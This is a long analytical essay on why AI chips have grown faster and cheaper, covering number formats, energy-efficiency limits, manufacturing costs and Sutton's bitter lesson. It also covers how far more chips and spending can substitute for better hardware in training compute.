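The number formats went from 32 bits to 8. The saving is more than fourfold because, as in Dean's example, multipliers shrink faster than the number of bits they handle.

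The second factor comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a processor does any arithmetic, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), however much arithmetic follows. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips have instructions that multiply small matrices, each performing dozens or hundreds of multiplications. For the largest such instruction Dally lists, the overhead is only 16% of the energy used for arithmetic. General-purpose processors can use this method much less, because most programs do not repeat one operation billions of times.

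Skipping zeros doubles the speed only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Developers can often adjust a trained network to fit this pattern, but the speedup does not apply to every calculation.

Dally's breakdown comes from the company that sells the chips, and its total overstates the H100's gain by counting 8-bit operations as equal to the K20X's 32-bit ones. With 16-bit arithmetic and without skipping zeros, the H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, about 250 times the K20X's speed. The factor of 2.5 for smaller transistors may also be too low, because the circuits for matrix instructions take up space that was available partly because transistors had shrunk.

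Computer games give a rough idea of how much denser transistors help when designers cannot switch to 8-bit numbers and matrix instructions. Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 had about 9.4 times as many transistors as its GTX 590 of 2011 and ran games about 5.4 times as fast. Performance therefore doubled about three times for every four doublings of the transistor count. For AI, Dally's figures imply that smaller transistors contributed only about an eighth of the doublings in performance. Their true contribution to AI probably lies between these two estimates, but closer to Dally's, because the performance of AI chips grew far more than their transistor counts.

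Nvidia has promoted an even faster trend, known as Huang's law. One version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with zeros skipped. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison mixes number formats, and that the number of bits cannot keep falling. Their own highest estimate is 73% a year. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros accounts for another two. Without these, the gain is about 130-fold. The B200 also has two large chips in one package, so the gain per chip is about 65-fold.

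A summary of a lecture by Dally in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) puts the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years, and lists 4-bit formats and multi-chip packages among the causes. Putting two chips in one package makes a GPU faster, but it makes computation cheaper only if the package costs less than two separate GPUs.

### What better software can add

Koomey expects further gains from software, algorithms and the organisation of hardware, which he calls the top of the computing stack, with transistors at the bottom. He cites *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article by Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues.

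An ordinary program can leave almost all of a modern processor idle. One example is matrix multiplication written as three nested loops in Python, a language that favours ease of writing over speed. A programmer can rewrite the loops in a faster language, divide the work between the processor's cores, keep the data in the fastest memory and use instructions that handle several numbers at once. Together, these changes can make the same calculation many thousands of times faster on the same machine.

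Matrix multiplication is also most of what AI chips do, so Nvidia's engineers have already tuned it carefully. Developers who use Nvidia's software libraries therefore already have most of the improvements on that list. Dally's slides report that better software still made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a set of standard training tests over about two and a half years. But the A100 was new at the start of that period, which is when a chip's software usually improves most. A gain of this size is closer to that from a new process node than to the speedup of thousands of times that is possible when optimizing a careless program.

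### How long these gains can continue

The number formats are closest to their limit. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32 bits to 4, and a number needs at least one bit. By the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would make the chips four times faster, if models still worked with 1-bit numbers.

Dally proposes using the remaining bits better by storing numbers in a logarithmic format, where the gaps between representable numbers grow in proportion to the numbers themselves. With four bits, rounding can change a value by up to 33% in an integer format but only 9% in a logarithmic one. Multiplication also becomes easier, because it only requires adding logarithms. Addition becomes harder, so Nvidia's engineers have looked for ways to do the difficult step once for a whole sum. These methods make low precision usable for more tasks, but they cannot deliver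 another reduction as large as the one from 32 bits to 4.

Improving matrix instructions can't save much more energy either. If designers eliminated the remaining 16% overhead, the energy per operation would fall by about 14%. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's website, Rick Merritt writes that engineers once relied on the physics of smaller transistors but now need new inventions for each new processor. He doesn't quote a forecast, and inventions don't arrive on a regular schedule as smaller transistors did under Moore's law.

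A larger source of savings may be the rest of the chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform in a clock cycle. They assume that at least a third of the chip is used for this kind of arithmetic, which gives about 49,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. The other transistors control the calculation, store numbers and move them around, and any useful chip needs some of them. But a chip that did fewer kinds of work could use fewer, so designers may be able to eliminate part of this tenfold difference.

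#### Memory and real workloads

The gap between arithmetic and memory that the Asterisk essay described is still widening. Among Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth has grown 32.5% a year, which compounds to about 17-fold over ten years. For programs limited by bandwidth, performance per dollar has grown about 8% a year instead of 41%. Designers can reduce the problem by reusing each number many times once it is on the chip, and matrix multiplication allows much more reuse than most calculations.

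Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. In figures Dally cites for an older process node, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading one from main memory takes 640. Density still matters here, because denser transistors leave room for more on-chip memory, which lets a chip read from main memory less often, and on-chip memory is now the part shrinking most slowly.

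Both price-performance studies use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. Nvidia calculates its peaks from a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The shortfall would not affect the growth rates if it were proportionally the same for every chip, but it may be larger for newer chips as memory speed falls further behind processor speed.

According to Dally's slides, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast on the standard training tests as the A100 had been at its first submission, and software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures apply to the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of about 2.7, while peak speed rose by a factor of 3.2. The peak figures slightly overstated the hardware's progress, but the software gains more than made up the difference. These are the vendor's best cases, and a less carefully tuned program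 could do worse.

#### Manufacturing costs

Each new process node costs more to build and run than the last. By 2021 a factory for the most advanced chips cost up to $20 billion, and manufacturers paid about $20,000 for a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. If the price of a wafer keeps rising as fast as density does, shrinking a transistor no longer makes it cheaper.

For AI chips, though, the wafer is a small part of the price. About 60 chips of the largest size fit on one wafer. Even if half of them were unusable, the silicon for each good chip would cost about $670, while Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. Assuming half are unusable is cautious, because Nvidia can still sell a chip with a few defective cores. The H100's design has 18,432 processing cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 in use. If wafer prices doubled and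 Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price of an H100 would rise by about 2%.

The rest of the price pays for memory, packaging, development and profit, which competition could reduce. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 2.3 times as much. The comparison favours Google, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Still, the difference suggests that AI computation could become considerably cheaper without technical progress, though this too would happen only once.

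Chip manufacturing might even become cheaper if transistors stopped shrinking. Chipmakers now have only a few years to recover the cost of a leading factory before a newer one overtakes it. If factories stopped becoming outdated so quickly, chipmakers could spread that cost over decades.

#### Energy

Improvement in energy efficiency has slowed more clearly than improvement in price-performance. Koomey's law is the observation that operations per joule doubled about every year and a half. According to Ho and colleagues, that pace held from 1946 to 2000, and efficiency has since doubled about every 2.7 years.

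*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the energy used per operation is approaching a floor of about 100 femtojoules, and that further progress needs new devices and materials. The review cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their estimate of the limit is about 500 times lower for 4-bit operations. Nvidia's B300 already uses about 79 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, going by its peak speed and rated power, so 100 femtojoules is closer to what current chips use than to a limit.

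Ho and colleagues worked out the limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors, in steps:

1. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. A transistor needs roughly ten to a hundred times that much to store a bit reliably. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.
2. A 4-bit operation has to switch some number of transistors. They allow between 30, for a bare and very efficient multiplier, and 3,000, for a multiplier with realistic control circuits.
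3. Multiplying the two gives the energy per operation, and dividing one joule by it gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.
4. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, and some current leaks through transistors that are not switching. Adding these costs lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

That is about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The wires matter so much because charging a centimetre of wire takes about the same energy however thin it is. Shrinking makes transistors more efficient but helps the wires only by shortening them, and designers have tended to add more wire as chips grew.

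A 200-fold improvement takes between seven and eight doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, it would be reached in about 2044. The fastest Nvidia GPUs have doubled their 16-bit operations per watt every 1.6 years, and at that rate it would be reached by about 2035. Ho and colleagues aimed only to be right within a factor of ten, so either date could be off by a decade or so. Their limit also leaves out reversible circuits, which would need a very different design but would recover most of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat.

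One of Nvidia's test chips shows that efficiency can improve without a change in the underlying technology. It performs 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The test chip uses 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and reaches this efficiency only at its lowest voltage. Transistors switch slowly at low voltage, so a buyer would need more silicon for the same speed. Cheap transistors would make the extra silicon worth buying, so saving energy in this way still depends on Moore's law.

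For now, AI chips cost more to buy than to power. An H100 running at 700 watts for five years uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,100, roughly a tenth of the chip's price, excluding cooling. But if the price of a given amount of performance fell tenfold and its energy use stayed the same, electricity would cost as much as the hardware. That would take less than six years if performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured. Energy efficiency therefore has to keep improving too if the full cost of computation is to fall at anything like that rate.

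### What still depends on density

Scientific computing shows what happens without the special methods, because many simulations need 64-bit numbers and can't use low precision. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, because the company used the chip space for AI circuits instead. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Some of the progress in AI chips therefore came from taking space that had served other users, and Nvidia has little of that space left to take. The trade publication The Next Platform (2025) notes that supercomputers fell behind their old rate of growth many years ago and would need enormous investment to return to it.

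In AI, transistor density now matters most for on-chip memory, wire length and the energy used each time a transistor switches. It has mattered much less for the number of operations per dollar. But that number grew so fast partly because designers were replacing general-purpose circuits with specialised ones, which they can do only until further specialisation stops being useful.

The underlying rate is much lower. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that the raw speed of GPUs had grown by about 20% a year, before the additional gains from matrix circuits and simpler number formats. Dally's factor of 2.5 for smaller transistors comes to about 10% a year. A tenfold gain takes about thirteen years at 20% a year, roughly half as long as at 10%. Both rates are for chip speed, and chips have also become more expensive, so the gain per dollar would be smaller still.

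How soon growth falls to such rates depends on how much inefficiency designers can still remove. If they removed all of the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100, and the whole saving were passed on to buyers, growth would continue at 49% a year for about six years. After that, computation could keep getting cheaper at that rate only with denser transistors, much cheaper manufacturing or a different kind of hardware.

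## The view that scarce computation would turn research toward human-like learning

Some people have welcomed the end of Moore's law, because they expect it to push AI researchers toward better ideas. The futurist John Smart told the magazine WIRED that it would allow a jump from machine intelligence that people engineer from the top down to a "natural" kind, as Perlongo (2016) reported in *Why the death of Moore's Law*. The full argument has five steps:

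1. Computation stops getting cheaper.
2. AI stops improving through extra computation alone.
3. Researchers look for methods that need less computation.
4. People learn from a few examples, which shows that such methods exist.
5. Research therefore turns toward methods that learn as people do.

Computation on AI chips is still getting cheaper, so the scarcity this view assumes has not arrived. Researchers still need to test separately whether extra computation is ceasing to help. They also need to test the comparison with people, who need few examples but may do a great deal of computing on each one.

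### Three versions of the argument

In his reply to Sutton, Brooks wrote that a training set can hold billions of examples, while a person may need only a handful to learn the same thing. He thought that machines lacked built-in knowledge, among other things. His example was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. They also have colour constancy, the ability to see an object's colour as the same in different light. Brooks argued that tens of millions of training images were too few for a network to learn colour constancy.

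He also gave convolution as an example of built-in knowledge that saves computation. Convolution encodes the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He estimated that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

Thompson and colleagues forecast that expensive computation would push researchers toward more efficient methods, which is close to the third step. But few of the methods they surveyed resemble human learning. Engineers can remove connections from a trained network or store its numbers less precisely. Thompson and colleagues cite twofold and eightfold savings from such methods, many of which reduce the computation needed to run a network but not to train it. Software can also search for network designs that need less computation, although the search itself takes a lot.

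Neuro-symbolic AI is the closest method to human learning on their list. It combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules so that a system can explore a problem with less data. They also list models that use knowledge of physics and engineering, which have already outperformed deep learning at recognising known objects such as vehicles. A laboratory that needed to save computation could choose any of these methods, so scarcity alone does not lead to human-like learning.

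James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a more ambitious version in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017), in which knowledge of the brain could replace smaller transistors as the source of steady progress in computing. Smaller electronics had let neuroscientists record thousands of neurons at a time. Aimone expected these recordings to lead to better theories of the brain, and the theories to better algorithms and computers, which would help neuroscientists analyse more recordings.

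Aimone saw that a single gain in efficiency from copying the brain would not replace Moore's law. To measure continuing progress, he suggested tracking the amount of high-quality training data that an algorithm requires. But this measures sample efficiency, not compute efficiency, and Aimone himself doubted that it would suit later kinds of algorithm.

Aimone's own history of the field is also discouraging, because knowledge of the brain does not seem to turn into better algorithms at a steady rate. Deep learning relied mostly on ideas that neuroscientists had established by the 1950s. Neuroscientists have studied the hippocampus, a region important for memory, about as thoroughly as the visual cortex, yet Aimone found that their work on it had had almost no influence on research into computer memory. The cycle he describes also began with the shrinking of electronics, so the end of Moore's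 law could slow it down.

### Reaching the same conclusion without scarce chips

More recent calls for new learning methods mostly give reasons other than scarce computation. In November 2025, for example, Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

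One of Sutskever's reasons was that developers will run out of text for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Another was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. None of this depends on chips getting worse, and Sutskever argued that scarce computation had held back new ideas in the past. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could give only small demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

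Today's computers make such demonstrations much easier. Each of the experiments that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which Sutskever equated to about two current ones. If he is right, plentiful computation helps researchers try unusual ideas, and a shortage would delay the change that the redirection argument predicts.

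Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more computation. Sutskever agreed, but thought that his company, which had raised $3 billion, had enough computation to prove its ideas. He has an interest in saying so, because his competitors have far more money.

Sutskever also considered whether evolution explains why people learn so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but human vision may owe a lot to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. Evolution cannot have prepared people for mathematics or programming in the same way, yet they learn those quickly too. He concluded that people have a better general way of learning, and that machines could have one as well. But he said neurons might do more computing than researchers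 think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

The best example of human-like learning that would reduce the need for computation is the use of a value function, which Sutskever discussed. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going. If the estimate shows after a thousand steps that an approach is failing, the model can learn from the mistake without finishing the attempt. Sutskever thinks people have a very reliable value function, which is how learner drivers can tell without a teacher that they are driving badly. He thinks a model could learn everything without one, only more slowly, but he gave no estimate of how much computation it would save.

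An early 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib cites energy costs and limited data, and concludes that AI will need efficiency and better algorithms to improve much further. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that asking for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. He was right, because Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, not to inventing new ways to learn.

### Building in knowledge or learning from experience

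People who call for human-like learning may want to build in knowledge that people have, as Brooks does with colour constancy. Or they may want a general learner that starts with little knowledge and learns from its own experience, as animals do. Sutton opposes building in knowledge and has spent his career on learning from experience.

Sutton described this kind of learning in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. A system repeatedly senses its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. It learns which actions bring reward and what is likely to happen after each one. To learn from rewards that come much later, it can use temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped invent. A chess program, for example, keeps an estimate of its chance of winning. If it captures a piece and the estimate rises, the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture, before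 the game ends.

Sutton argued that learning from what people have written gives language models no goal, and so no standard for judging a response right or wrong. He also said that they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed out that developers now use reinforcement learning to give these models goals, such as solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical steps, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. This is a narrower criticism than his claim that language models have no goals.

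Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how, and that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. It may still improve sample efficiency a lot, since a person who copies an expert avoids many failed attempts. A machine that learned as a squirrel does might therefore need far more trials than a person.

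Sutton prefers learning from experience because he expects human data to run out, while a system that acts in the world can always collect more. Such systems could therefore be "much more scalable", which means they could make good use of even more computation. He wants research to change direction, but his reason has little to do with saving computation, and he does not rely on scarce computation to cause the change.

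He is now trying to build such a system at Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they described their plans for a network that can keep learning while it is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the network learned before. In Sutton's remedy, each connection learns how fast it should change, so that most of them barely move when a new example arrives. The algorithm also keeps adding new units with random connections, so that the network doesn't run out of units that can learn new things.

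Their target is a network with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. Javed said that this is impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He expects better algorithms and cheaper, more efficient computation to make it possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, a system that needs 2,000 watts today will need 20 in ten years. He called this rate Moore's law, but the calculation depends on energy efficiency:

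| Doubling time for efficiency | Gain in ten years | Power needed by a system that uses 2,000 watts today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (Sutton's assumption) | 102 times | 20 watts |
| 1.6 years (the fastest Nvidia GPUs) | 76 times | 26 watts |
| 2.7 years (processors since 2000) | 13 times | 154 watts |

If chips improve only at the slowest of these rates, better algorithms will have to provide another improvement of nearly eightfold. A project to build machines that learn as animals do can therefore depend on better chips as much as any other AI project.

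### Whether language models illustrate the bitter lesson

Many developers have cited *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building ever larger language models. The Econlib essay counts these models as evidence for Sutton, because general networks trained on huge amounts of text overtook systems that used rules from linguistics. Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they improved enormously with computation but he expects their dependence on human text to hold them back eventually.

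ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), an essay published by a machine learning conference, goes further and argues that language models may not fit even a soft reading of Sutton, in which methods relying on computation have beaten those relying on human knowledge. It separates this from a hard reading, in which scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's essay was about the knowledge that researchers put into their systems, not the knowledge in the training data. A chess program can produce as many games as it needs by playing against itself, but a person has to write each useful text. Using text from another model doesn't remove the dependence on people, because that model learned from them too.

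The essay compares today's selection of training data with the older practice of writing rules by hand. Developers now choose data partly by testing which kinds raise a model's score on particular benchmarks. Brooks had made a similar objection in 2019. He called it "sleight of hand" to move human work into network designs and labelled data and then say the machine had learned without people.

These critics are right that people supply much of the knowledge in a language model. But Sutton's argument was mainly about whether a method keeps improving as computation grows. A handwritten grammar rule does not improve with more computation, while a larger network can learn more from the same text, and developers could collect more text for many years without changing their methods. Language models therefore support the bitter lesson as long as new data remains available. After that, they could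 become another case in which human knowledge helped at first but later limited progress.

The ICLR essay does not accept Sutton's solution. It argues that if a system has to model what people know, people will always have to supply some of the data, and developers should reward them for it. It also warns that learning from real experience can harm others, for example if a company trains its customer service chatbot on customers, who then suffer from its mistakes.

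Patel suggested a compromise in which a language model serves as the starting point and then learns from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to people with more scalable methods. He admitted that he was speculating about why this happens. His best example is AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But AlphaZero knew the exact rules of its games and could practise at almost no risk, and most real tasks offer neither advantage. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

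### The hardware lottery

The redirection argument assumes that researchers who are short of computation can turn to other methods. Sara Hooker, then at Google Research, gave reasons to expect the opposite in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

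Her main example is neural networks, which lost out to other ideas for decades because they lacked adequate hardware. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and the networks succeeded only after researchers adapted graphics chips (GPUs) built for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

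While Moore's law and Dennard scaling held, hardware companies had little reason to build specialised chips, because the next general-purpose processor would soon catch up. Now that general-purpose processors improve more slowly, specialised chips are worth building. According to figures Hooker cites, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Companies therefore design for methods they expect customers to use for years, which in practice are methods that are already popular.

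This can block a method that saves computation. Suppose a new learning method needs a tenth as many operations as the standard one, but AI chips perform its operations at a twentieth of the speed. The new method then takes twice as long. If general-purpose chips doubled in speed every two years, its inventors could wait two years and match the speed of today's standard method. If those chips stop improving, the inventors need a chip of their own, and few investors will pay for one before the method has succeeded.

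Hooker gives a real example in capsule networks, an image recognition design intended to handle rotated objects better and to represent how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but much worse on GPUs and TPUs. It is hard to know whether they would have succeeded on other hardware, as Hooker says of such cases in general, and they may not have been good enough.

Methods designed to save computation can face the same problem. Removing individual connections from a network reduces the number of operations, but the chips of 2020 could not take advantage of the scattered zeros this leaves. Hooker expected chip designers to fix this, and Nvidia has done so in part, with chips that can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern. Designers were willing to help because removing connections improves the networks their customers already use, whereas no customers yet use a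 completely different way of learning.

Brooks raised a related objection in 2019. Companies were building special-purpose chips to run trained networks on less power, and he warned that this would tie the hardware to one network structure, so that every new machine learning problem would need new hardware. That was too pessimistic, because AI chips are specialised for a type of arithmetic more than for any one network. Researchers used GPUs to train AlexNet to recognise images and later to train transformers to process language, since both designs consist largely of matrix multiplication.

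That still leaves many possible methods at a disadvantage, and chips may become more specialised. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, an alternative that generates text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence chip design. It recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

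Hooker accepts many of the arguments for human-like learning. She notes that brains learn from far fewer labelled examples than neural networks, use little energy and adjust their connections locally, without passing a signal back through the whole network. She suspects that the next breakthrough may need a different combination of algorithm, hardware and software. But she expects the end of Moore's law to make one harder to find, because specialised chips make unusual approaches more expensive to try.

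Javed described a similar obstacle inside companies. A new approach usually performs worse than the current one at first, and he thinks large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. Scarce computation could make them even less patient, because any chips they gave to an unproven method would be unavailable for products that already earn money. But it could also make the savings from a new method more valuable. The best evidence of which effect is stronger would come from laboratories that have had to work with fewer chips than their competitors.

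## How long more chips and more money can replace better chips

A developer whose chips stop getting faster can still increase training compute by using more chips or running them for longer. Since 2018, each of these has contributed more to the growth in training compute than faster chips have. But beyond some length a training run stops being worthwhile, and more chips require factories, power and money. How soon a slowdown in chip progress would hold AI back depends on how long developers can keep adding chips and lengthening runs.

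### Chip speed, number of chips and training time

A model's training compute is roughly the speed of each chip, times the number of chips, times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
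| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Chip speed | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three. The natural logarithms of 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41 are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.34, which add up to 1.29. The number of chips accounted for 0.52 ÷ 1.29, or about 41%, of the growth. Developers may also have increased their use of each chip's capacity by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out of the analysis.

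Together the three trends multiply training compute by 3.65 a year. Here is what happens over five years if some of them stop:

| Case | Growth a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 3.65 times | 640 times |
| Chip speed frozen | 2.59 times | 116 times |
| Training time frozen | 2.38 times | 77 times |
| Chip speed and training time frozen | 1.69 times | 14 times |

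The totals are probably too low. Epoch AI directly estimates that training compute grows 4.17-fold a year, or about 1,260-fold over five years. Multiplying the separate trends gives a lower figure because many models lack data on at least one factor. The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the totals.

If chip speed alone stopped improving, training compute after five years would be 5.6 times lower than it would otherwise be. Developers would still reach the 640-fold gain, but after 6.8 years instead of five. An end to the growth in training time would delay them slightly more. If chip speed and training time both stopped growing, the same gain would take more than twelve years.

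These cases assume that developers keep adding chips at the same rate however well the chips perform. Developers might add more to compensate, which would require the number of chips to grow 2.38-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold. They might also add fewer, since a chip that does less for its price is a worse investment. The physical factors alone aren't enough to predict which, because they don't include chip prices.

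### The same exercise in dollars

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training the largest models is growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance gives 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the training compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023.

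In this version, more chips and longer runs both count as spending, since a developer who rents a chip for twice as long pays twice as much. Spending then accounts for 76% of the growth and better price-performance for 24%:

| Case | Growth a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance both grow | 5.2 times | 3,900 times |
| Price-performance frozen | 3.5 times | 525 times |
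| Spending frozen | 1.49 times | 7.3 times |
| Both frozen | None | None |

If chips stopped improving in price-performance, training compute would be lower by a factor of 7.3, whether or not spending grows. While spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer can make up that loss in about 19 months. If spending also stopped growing, the developer could not make up the loss, and training compute would stop growing. Better chips are therefore a minor source of growth in training compute now, but would become the main source once spending stops growing.

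If spending did keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost $525 billion five years later.

A developer's total computing power can keep growing for a while after its spending levels off, because old chips keep working. Suppose each chip lasts five years, and a company's yearly purchases, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5-fold a year and then stay constant. The company's total computing power triples over the next four years without any improvement in the chips, and then stops growing.

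### The longest useful training run

A longer training run uses more computation, but the developer is stuck with the methods and chips it started with. Beyond some length, the developer would do better to start later with better methods and chips.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold, for a combined gain of 4.05-fold. If a developer wants to finish on a fixed date, a run that lasts T years ends with methods and chips that are T years out of date, so its effective computation is proportional to T ÷ 4.05ᵀ. This is largest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. A four-month run achieves 80% of that maximum, a one-year run 94% and an eighteen-month run 70%.

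Training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace, it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029 for the date and 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit.

If chips stopped improving, a developer would lose less by starting a training run early, so longer runs would make sense. With only the threefold improvement in algorithms, the best length would be 10.9 months. That would allow a one-time gain of about 27% more computation from the same chips.

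After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep up the growth. They could build each site more quickly or divide a training run between sites. Epoch AI thinks they could also add new chips during a run.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Renting more chips takes almost no time if someone else has already installed them. As projects get larger, developers have to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI estimated the wait, or lead time, at each scale:

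| Investment in computing by one developer | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
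| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors who want to see whether one generation of models makes money before they pay for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the growing delays.

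The argument depends on investors waiting for results, but so far they often haven't. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its spending would then grow faster than the 2.2-fold rate that longer waits were supposed to reduce.

Builders have also become faster. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch first gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Hyperion, a very large data centre Meta is building, but now expects it to have as much computing power as 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project, but they don't suggest that waits are getting longer.

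Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months. But chip factories are harder to speed up than data centres, and developers have not yet needed new factories on the scale shown in the table's last row.

Longer waits also make misjudging demand more expensive. Developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Buying too much wipes out their profits, while buying too little sends customers to a competitor.

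### Shortages of chips, memory and power

In the autumn of 2026, companies had more money for data centres than they could spend on schedule. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks the capital spending of large technology companies, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. His *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) explains that Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes continuing shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres.

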